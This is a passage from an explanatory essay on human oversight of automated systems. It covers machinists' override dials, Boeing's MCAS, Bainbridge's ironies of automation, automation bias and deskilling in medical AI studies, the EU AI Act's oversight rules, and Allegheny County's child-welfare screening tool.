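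*Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011; first published in 1984), a history, describes how managers and operators fought over those dials. Operators needed them because tools wore down, castings were uneven and programmers made mistakes. John Glavin, who ran a $300,000 boring mill at a Westinghouse plant in Pennsylvania, once had a tape that moved the table sideways while a drill was seven inches deep in the metal. The machine threw the two-pound drill 50 feet and knocked a helper's hat off. Glavin said he always kept both hands ready to stop the machine.

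Operators also used the dials to slow the work down. At TRW's plant in Cleveland, supervisors noticed that every feed dial was at 80 per cent, on every shift. At that setting, an eight-minute cut takes ten minutes. Worn tools and rough castings would need different settings on different jobs, so the identical settings suggest that the operators had agreed on a pace.

TRW's managers responded by programming the feed at 120 per cent of the rate they wanted. If the right feed for a part was 10 centimetres a minute, they would program 12, and an operator who turned the dial to 80 per cent would get 9.6, close to the target. But a new operator who trusted the tape and left the dial at 100 per cent would cut the metal 20 per cent too fast.

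Some managers elsewhere locked the dials to stop the slowdown, although this made the parts worse. At Hamilton Standard, an aircraft-parts maker, managers installed switches that secretly disconnected the dial, so an operator could turn it down and wrongly believe he had slowed the machine. At General Electric's aircraft-engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, operators misled managers by using a screwdriver to move the face of the dial, so that it read 100 per cent while the machine ran more slowly.

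Managers had good reason to care about the pace of work, because the machines were expensive. On a modern machine, leaving the dial that sets the speed of movements between cuts at 25 per cent adds seven hours to a run of 1,000 parts, according to Modern Machine Shop's *Monitoring Important Control Panel Functions*. But managers also wanted control over the workforce. Willard Rockwell, chairman of the manufacturer North American Rockwell, told an industry audience in 1968 that numerical control was "restoring control of shop operations to management".

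The evidence that the tape did the job better than a machinist was much weaker than the case for running the machines faster. Science for the People's *Technology and Productivity* says it was hard to tell in advance whether numerical control or conventional machining was better for a given part. At Lynn, GE paid operators of tape-controlled lathes less than conventional lathe operators because it believed that the tape removed the need for judgement. It told the union that once the machine had started, an operator could do nothing if the tape went wrong. The union replied that the operator could see when the machine was removing too much metal and stop it.

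The results at Lynn supported the union. Noble reports frequent breakdowns, a lot of scrap and programmers with little or no experience of machining. The operators went on strike over pay for a week in October 1964. GE eventually gave them more responsibility and control over production in a scheme called the Pilot Program. Morale improved and the scrap rate fell, but GE ended the scheme after a few years. It said extending it would cost too much, while a union official believed the company was losing control of the workforce.

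Noble's account of why managers adopted numerical control divided historians and engineers. B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die software company, objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that about 90 per cent of numerically controlled machines were in small workshops, where machinists still ran the process. He said he had never seen a workshop adopt the technology successfully without an experienced machinist in charge. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied with a 1983 survey in which factories with more than 100 employees had 60 per cent of the machines. If Fallows's figures are right, the conditions Noble describes could have applied to most of the machines, but small workshops were a large exception.

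Locking the dials also discarded information, because operators sometimes turned them for good reasons. One aerospace workshop instead wrote software to record every adjustment an experienced machinist made, according to Modern Machine Shop's *Overriding the Skills Shortage*. The next time the job came up, the machine repeated his adjustments, whoever was operating it. This kept the corrections that made good parts, but it might threaten the machinist's position as much as a lock would, because the workshop needed his skill only once for each job. Repeating the adjustments would also work less well when the next batch of castings was rough in different places.

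### A system the pilots had never heard of

Boeing's 737 MAX, a new version of its best-selling airliner, entered service in 2017 with a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. MCAS countered the aircraft's tendency to pitch up by automatically pushing the nose down if a sensor indicated too high an angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing wanted the MAX to feel the same to pilots as the previous generation of 737s, according to Fortune (2020), so MCAS was not a response to evidence that pilots were bad at correcting the pitch themselves.

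A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and another in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people in all. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, a single faulty sensor each time made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could no longer recover. Pilots could disable MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail, but first they had to work out what was moving it.

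Boeing had made that very difficult. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic majority staff wrote in 2020, found that the company had removed references to MCAS from the information it gave pilots. It had also rejected adding a light to show that MCAS was active. According to Business Jet Traveler, a separate alert meant to tell crews when the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed didn't work on about 80 per cent of the fleet, and Boeing did not disclose this.

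In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and concluded that the result could be catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds. One simulator session can't establish a typical reaction time, but airline pilots who had never heard of MCAS would probably have needed longer than a test pilot working on the aircraft's development.

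MCAS and Auto-GCAS, the Air Force's system for keeping fighters from hitting the ground, can both control an aircraft's movement without the pilot's approval. Pilots could disable either system, but F-16 pilots knew about Auto-GCAS and recognised its manoeuvre, whereas Boeing introduced MCAS without telling airline pilots. Auto-GCAS also returned control once the aircraft was clear of the ground, while MCAS could start again after the pilots had pulled the nose back up.

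The US aviation regulator, the FAA, required Boeing to make MCAS use two sensors before the MAX could fly passengers again, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*.

### When removing control is defensible

A trial can show that operators' overrides do more harm than good in the cases it includes. But if an organisation then removes the overrides, operators can no longer catch failures that the trial didn't include, so the organisation has to know in advance how the system can fail. The designers of the warfarin block had allowed one exception, for preventing pneumonia, but missed others.

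They might have found the others by first running the block silently, recording the orders it would have stopped but letting them through. Doctors could then have reviewed those orders for any that patients needed at once. Four delayed patients in 194 alerts is about 2 per cent. At that rate, a review of 50 orders would have had a 65 per cent chance of including at least one such case, and a review of 150 a 96 per cent chance. This would have taken a few months and delayed nobody's treatment.

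The system also needs independent information about what it controls. Suppose an angle-of-attack sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading on one flight in 100,000. The table uses invented figures for ten million flights to compare a system that acts on one sensor with a system that acts only if two agree and otherwise turns itself off.

| Arrangement | Flights with a false nose-down command | Flights on which the system turns itself off |
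|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 0 |
| Two sensors that fail independently | 0.001 | 200 |
| Two sensors, with 1% of failures affecting both | 1 | 198 |

A second sensor makes false commands far less common, but how much less depends on whether the same fault can affect both sensors. If one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, such as ice or a maintenance mistake, false commands are a thousand times more common than if the sensors were fully independent. When the two sensors disagree, their readings don't show which one is wrong, so the system has to turn itself off more often, and the operator must still be able to do the job without it.

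A way back to manual control helps only if the operator can use it before the harm becomes irreversible. A doctor could phone the pharmacist in minutes, which was fast enough for any of the four patients, but their treatment was still delayed. The hospitals needed to make sure doctors knew they could phone and did so, or have a pharmacist call them whenever the block stopped an order. On the MAX, crews had seconds, and a procedure that began with diagnosing the fault could take too long. An organisation should time the whole sequence, from the first sign of trouble until the operator has control, with people who don't know that a failure is coming.

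A drone pilot on another continent may be worse than the drone's own computer at correcting a bad landing, and can do nothing if the control link fails. The drone then needs a safe action that it can take alone, and that action must remain safe for long enough. Circling in a holding pattern, for example, is safe only until the fuel runs out, as it did on two Gray Eagle drones.

Operators can get round a lock more easily if they know about it. Gagarin's colleagues told him the code, and the machinists at Lynn knew which dial to alter. Managers at Hamilton Standard avoided that problem by disconnecting the dials in secret. But an operator who turned down the feed to save a part would then have misjudged what the machine was about to do. He also couldn't have reported that the lock was ruining parts if he didn't know it was there. A lock that works only while operators are unaware of it is therefore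 unsafe on machinery that can injure people.

The law didn't require Boeing to tell its customers or the FAA about the test pilot's ten-second response. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) criticised Boeing's management for a lack of transparency, and the full report argued that the law should require companies to disclose such results.

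## What happens to operators who become supervisors

When an organisation hands a task to a system, it usually keeps the operators on to watch the system and step in when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this job is often harder than their old one, though it looks easier, and that automation takes away the practice they need to do it. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where control-room operators keep a process such as a chemical reaction running steadily.

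### The tasks left over

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as he can. The operators keep the tasks he can't work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks to form a sensible job, and they tend to be the difficult ones. The operators must now also check that the system is working properly and take over when it isn't.

Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator raising a tank from 60 to 70 degrees makes a few adjustments, and the temperature climbs smoothly. A beginner overshoots to 76, corrects too far and drops to 66. Skills like this fade without use, so an expert who has spent two years watching the system may handle the tank like a beginner. When the temperature swings, he also can't easily tell whether the equipment is faulty or he is controlling it badly. And he is likely to take over only when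 something has gone wrong, which is when he needs more skill than usual.

The supervisor also needs to understand the process well enough to deal with unfamiliar problems. Bainbridge argued that people build this knowledge by acting and seeing the results, and that they recall it easily only if they use it often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Many supervisors in 1983 had once run their plants by hand, and she reported concern that the automated plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations wouldn't have. If so, an organisation that judges its supervisors in the first few years after a handover will overestimate their successors.

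Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor responding to an alarm has to act without that preparation, and the 737 MAX crews had to do the same when MCAS pushed the nose down.

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She pointed out that a skilled operator knows he can take over if necessary, while one who only watches has a very boring and very responsible job, with no chance to acquire the skills it requires. Whatever their motives, the night operators stayed in practice by running the plant by hand.

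### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments which found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore use automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice if an alarm stops working. Some managers make operators write down the readings at regular intervals, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

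A control system can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank springs a leak that grows by 2 per cent of the normal inflow each day, and the system can raise the inflow by up to 20 per cent. The level will look normal for ten days. On the eleventh it will start to fall, and the supervisor will take over a tank with a large leak and no spare inflow. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor unusual movements in what they control and fail obviously.

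Bainbridge's most serious objection was that the supervisor may be unable to check the system's decisions. The organisation installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the supervisor. If it also decides faster and takes more factors into account, the supervisor can't repeat its reasoning in time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. When the two disagree, nobody can say whose judgement should count. Doing the whole task by hand as a check can make performance worse. Bainbridge cited a study by Ephrath in which performance fell with computer help because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's.

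This objection is strongest where checking an answer takes as much work as producing it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, Sánchez (2026) suggests this may explain why AI help has worked better for some medical tasks than for others. A doctor can look at an image to check a spot that a program has marked as suspicious, but to check a proposed diagnosis for a complicated patient, she has to reason through the case again.

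In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who couldn't. The model scored 92 per cent on its own, yet access to it barely improved the doctors' scores. The trial didn't measure why, so the difficulty of checking the model's answers is only one possible explanation.

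Some failures can't be seen in any single case. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently tested it. Researchers who checked the program against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily work out either figure. She may notice that many alerts are false, but she has no list of the sepsis patients the program missed.

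Another program chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. American health services spend less on Black patients than on white patients who are equally ill, so the program treated Black patients as healthier than they were. According to Sánchez, its predictions were accurate, and the fault lay in the designers' decision to use cost as a measure of illness. A supervisor who checked the predictions against actual spending would therefore have found nothing wrong. In a simulation, predicting illness directly raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

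### Following wrong advice

Supervisors also make mistakes they could have avoided with the information in front of them. They accept wrong outputs despite contrary evidence (automation bias) and watch a system too little because it has been reliable so far (complacency).

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice about breast X-rays. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed a new AI system was suggesting a category for each one, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the readers' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

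The last column of the table combines the two results in proportion to the 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Readers | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking at the X-rays would have been right 70 per cent of the time. Only the very experienced readers did better, and only slightly. The other two groups followed most of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. If the suggestions had been right 95 per cent of the time and the very experienced readers had behaved in the same way, those readers would have been right only about 80 per cent of the time.

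These figures probably overstate what happens in a clinic. Real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40, no patient's treatment depended on the readings in the experiment, and a disagreement between neighbouring categories may not matter much. Sánchez therefore accepts the experiment as evidence that radiologists at every level can be misled, but not as an estimate of how often this happens in practice.

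Experience gave more protection in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), with and without AI markings. Inexperienced readers judged the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings unaided, but in only seven when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

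A marking on a scan points to a particular place that an expert can examine, which may be why the most experienced readers weren't misled. That would fit Sánchez's suggestion about checking. But each group's result is based on only 30 readings, and the study involved a different organ and a different kind of judgement.

The problem also occurs with human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary difficulty people have in recognising bad advice from a source they trust.

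Training doesn't necessarily prevent it. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult a language model on six written cases. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice that half of the doctors received on three cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

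### Missing what the system misses

A system can also mislead people by giving no warning. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI markings while researchers tracked their eyes. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39 per cent, compared with 71 per cent when they read the same cases unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. They seem to have taken the lack of a marking as evidence that there was no cancer.

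A system can help overall while making people worse at finding what it misses. Suppose it marks 90 of every 100 cancers, and readers find 95 per cent of the marked ones, compared with the 80 per cent they would have found unaided. The rates for the ten it misses come from the eye-tracking study.

| | Of 90 the system marks | Of 10 it misses | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers unaided | 72 | 7.1 | 79.1 |
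| Readers with the system | 85.5 | 3.9 | 89.4 |

The readers miss about three cancers they would otherwise have found, but find more than 13 they would otherwise have missed. A much larger trial suggests the balance can be favourable in practice. In a Swedish screening programme with about 106,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each mammogram in the usual way. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Reassuringly, cancers that came to light between screening rounds, which screening may have missed, were no more common in the AI group.

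In the invented example, readers catch only four of the ten cancers the system misses, so the hospital would be wrong to conclude from such a trial that its readers were a dependable check on the system.

### Sceptical supervisors

An organisation that has struggled to win acceptance for a system may get worse supervision if it gives the job to its most enthusiastic staff. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week or more earlier. Those who were sceptical of it caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, and attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic factors did.

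The researchers didn't assign these attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as taking more care over everything. The participants were also online workers doing a simple task with no careers at stake. Still, operators who resisted a handover may be among the best people to supervise the automated system. An organisation that dismisses them or wears them down could lose the staff most likely to notice when the system is wrong.

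Beck and colleagues also varied the work involved in correcting an error. Participants who had to supply the right figure as well as flag the wrong one were more likely to accept wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. An employer who makes supervisors fill in a form for every override should expect fewer overrides, including fewer useful ones. This is a drawback of the rule, suggested earlier, that a shop manager must give a reason for any large change to an order.

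### Colonoscopies on days without the computer

Bainbridge argued that people lose skills they no longer use, and a study of Polish doctors appeared to show this happening within months. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with better protection against cancer.

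In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced a program that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the program in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

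| Period | Program | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the program, the doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, though the data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. The doctors found nearly the same number of advanced adenomas per examination as before, so if they did become less observant, they seem to have missed mainly less advanced growths.

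The last row is harder to explain. Even with the program on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they started using it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such programs, because the doctors in the comparison groups had also been using them and had become worse at working alone. But both rates would also have been lower if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

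The mix of patients may well have changed, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that doctors with nearly twice the workload might have been rushed or tired. The extra examinations at least partly replaced screening work that had stopped, which weakens his objection. The possibility that people from the waiting lists differed from earlier patients is a more serious problem, because the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of the patients in the study.

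Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, for example by looking less carefully while they waited for the program to mark something. The distinction matters little to a patient examined without the program, but it affects the remedy. A doctor can change a habit as soon as she knows about it, while a lost skill takes practice to recover.

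van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, proposed a kinder interpretation. Doctors who can rely on a program to spot growths may turn their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They called this skill reallocation, and argued that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills people need when the program is absent or wrong. They wrote that the Polish study showed this was already happening, but the study didn't measure where the doctors directed their attention or even how long they spent looking. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own work as a source of hypotheses, and called for trials to establish whether the effect was real.

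### Newer evidence on lost skill

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without a detection program, then with one, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This is quicker to record than the adenoma rate because it doesn't need a laboratory test.

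| Doctors | Before | With the program | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The program helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, neither group did measurably better or worse after losing the program than before getting it.

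This result contradicts the Polish one less directly than it seems to, because the Polish doctors were still using the program on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people go back to working alone. If so, the loss would be a serious problem for an organisation whose system fails for a day, but a smaller one for an organisation that gives the system up.

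The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the program, and some doctors disliked its warning sound. If the experienced doctors mostly ignored the program, they never handed over the task of finding polyps and had no reason to lose the skill. The trial is also too small to rule out a loss. The statistical range for the experienced group includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

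Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which doctors' detection rates when working without the program held steady after its introduction. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seemed to improve faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But over three years doctors also improve through ordinary experience, which could hide some loss of skill.

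Together, these studies make it unlikely that using a detection program inevitably ruins a doctor's ability to detect abnormalities unaided, but they don't rule out a temporary loss of skill among doctors who alternate between working with and without it. The doctors studied also still held the camera and examined every patient. A plant operator who hasn't touched the controls for a year gets much less practice, so the colonoscopy results don't show that Bainbridge was wrong about such operators.

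### Keeping in practice

Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift or, where that is impractical, to have them practise on a simulator. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend that doctors spend some time working with the program switched off, with patients or in simulation.

When operators switch off a program to practise on real work, their results get worse during the practice. Suppose that doctors find adenomas in 30 per cent of patients with a program, 25 per cent without it if they stay in practice, and 19 per cent without it if they don't. If a hospital switches the program off for a tenth of examinations, doctors will find adenomas in about 0.5 fewer patients in every 100. But when the program breaks down, they will find them in six more patients in every 100 than they would have without the practice. Overall, the practice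 will help doctors find adenomas in more patients only if the program is unavailable more than about one day in thirteen.

Few hospitals would keep a program that unreliable, so the risk of breakdowns alone rarely justifies having doctors practise on patients without it. A simulator is a better choice if it teaches the same skill, because no patient loses the program's help. Practice on patients is easier to justify if it also helps doctors notice what the program misses while it is running, since that benefit would apply every day. None of the colonoscopy studies measured whether practice has this effect.

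Supervisors of a machine that fails once every three years get almost no experience of handling failures, so they need more deliberate practice than supervisors of a machine that fails every day. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. An organisation that bought such a system to save on skilled staff will find this hard to accept, particularly after two years without a failure.

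Bainbridge also warned against training operators only to follow written procedures, because they are there partly to deal with faults that nobody has foreseen and no procedure covers. Where a failure would do harm within seconds, practice may not be enough. She thought such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

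### Responsibility without control

Employers often still hold supervisors responsible for results they can no longer do much to change. Suppose a clerk has six hours to approve 360 welfare decisions made by a computer. Reading a file properly takes ten minutes, so she can read 36 and has to approve the other 324 unread. If the computer gets 5 per cent of decisions wrong, there are 18 errors. Even if she spots every error in the files she reads, she will find about two, and about 16 will go out with her approval.

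When someone finds one of those errors, the record will show that she approved it, although the managers who set her workload and chose the computer had much more control than she did over the number of errors.

Sánchez points out that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a computer's wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI also quoted by the Science Media Centre, expects this to push people towards agreeing with the computer, because a doctor who wrongly overrules it will have to defend that decision. If he is right, employers who keep a human supervisor as a safeguard may also be discouraging her from overruling the system.

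Holding people responsible can also help. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. That is plausible for a radiologist who has time to study each image but might otherwise just glance at the computer's answer. Accountability would do little for the clerk, who might read her 36 files more carefully but still couldn't read the rest.

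In a September 2026 opinion article cited by Sánchez, Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sokol advises doctors to be ready to justify accepting or rejecting a recommendation with reasons other than that the system made it, and to write those reasons down. This is sound advice for a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, but if the clerk spent one minute writing a reason for each decision, she would have no time left in her six hours to read the files.

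## Keeping a human override and testing whether it works

The welfare clerk with six hours for 360 files had the power to overrule the computer but not the time to use it. Her employer could let the computer decide alone, give her enough time to use that power properly, or divide the files so that the computer decides some and she decides the rest.

### Automate, veto or divide

Full automation makes most sense when the system does better than the operator on every kind of case that anyone can identify in advance. A person reviewing its output is then likely to add mistakes, as happened on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined. Automation also treats like cases alike. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites American studies in which judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white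 defendants with the same risk score. A program that applied the scores mechanically would not have done that, although the scores may be biased.

A veto protects people against faults that nobody foresaw. It also lets the operator consider things the system leaves out. For example, a judge passing sentence may receive an estimate of the defendant's risk of reoffending, but she also has to weigh the seriousness of the crime. If she had to follow the estimate, the sentence would depend only on risk.

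Dividing the cases lets the operator spend her time where it is most useful. If the shop's ordering program handles 160 products alone and the manager orders the other 40 herself, she has five times as long for each as when she checked all 200. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites a method of this kind that diagnosed medical cases more accurately than either people or the machine alone. It also cites a study of reoffending in which people and a program made systematically different predictions, but the researchers couldn't use the differences to improve the result. Dividing the cases requires a way to sort them in advance, and nobody checks the program's share, so a new fault there could go unnoticed for months.

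### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, and AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

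Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The provider has to help them stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

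The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" might include enough time to read the files, but a regulator or court would have to decide that.

Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could supply a clear display, a stop button and a warning about automation bias without knowing whether their users notice mistakes. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the law focuses on providers and does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. The clerk's employer, for example, sets her workload, and the software's maker may never learn what it is.

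None of these high-risk duties applies yet. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives the current dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, which names human oversight among the postponed duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of the technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

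### Can oversight rules do harm?

Green argues that rules like these can make matters worse. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence that people can provide the oversight that any of these three approaches requires.

An organisation can avoid a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve the output without reading it. Discretion to override the system helps only if people can tell when it is wrong, and Green cites many studies in which they couldn't. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. None of the policies that call for meaningful human involvement defines the term. Several recommend explaining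 the system's reasoning to the overseer, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

His example of the confusion is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court upheld the defendant's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to consult a score unless it may sometimes change a sentence, and when it does, those grounds no longer apply.

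Green's more serious charge is that human oversight makes flawed systems look respectable and leaves junior staff to take the blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The police chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, yet he blamed the arrest on sloppy investigators. A human veto can't make such an inaccurate system reliable. Even if officers dismissed nine out of ten wrong matches and kept every right one, they would still pursue about ten wrong people for every four right ones.

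Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before using it. He doesn't conclude that governments should never use algorithms or that they should let them decide alone.

The European Commission's draft guidelines would close one of the loopholes he describes. They state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a human overseer doesn't change what the system is for. Under the guidelines, a company couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a clerk who approves everything, but it could still comply on paper with a clerk who catches very few errors.

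*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) takes a different approach from the critics by examining when oversight is effective. It groups the factors that help or hinder an overseer under the system's design, the person and the working environment. This is more useful to an employer than a general verdict on oversight, and it fits Green's own demand for evidence about each arrangement.

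Green goes too far when he argues that an agency should improve or abandon any algorithm it wouldn't trust without many overrides. The car-parts retailer, for example, had good reason to keep both its program and its buyers' overrides for new products.

Some official guidance makes the opposite mistake. According to Green, data protection authorities have warned that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But if a system is right 98 per cent of the time, a perfect overseer will agree with it 98 per cent of the time, and an overseer who reads nothing might do the same. If an employer demanded more disagreement, both would make more mistakes.

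### The hotline in Allegheny County

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that uses hundreds of items from its records to score, from 1 to 20, how likely the authorities are to remove each child from home and how likely someone is to report the child again. The screener sees the highest score for any child in the case. If a removal score is 18 or more, the program marks the call for mandatory investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

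The county later discovered that some of the program's database searches had been wrongly returning zeros, so it missed parts of a family's history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The fault had accidentally created an experiment that researchers could not ethically have run, in which screeners saw false scores about real children. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores up to December 2017 and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen.

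The screeners had clearly been using the program. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after its introduction, but their choice of calls changed. Among calls that should have been marked mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

They also departed from the program more often when its score was wrong.

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score shown was 11–15 but should have been higher | Nearly 60% |
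| Score shown was 11–15, all others | About 30% |
| Marked mandatory, all calls | 66% |
| Marked mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Screeners were about as likely to investigate a call that deserved the mandatory mark whatever score they saw, even if the removal score was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. There was no clear sign that they noticed these errors below the highest scores, and they investigated more than half of the calls that the program had marked mandatory by mistake.

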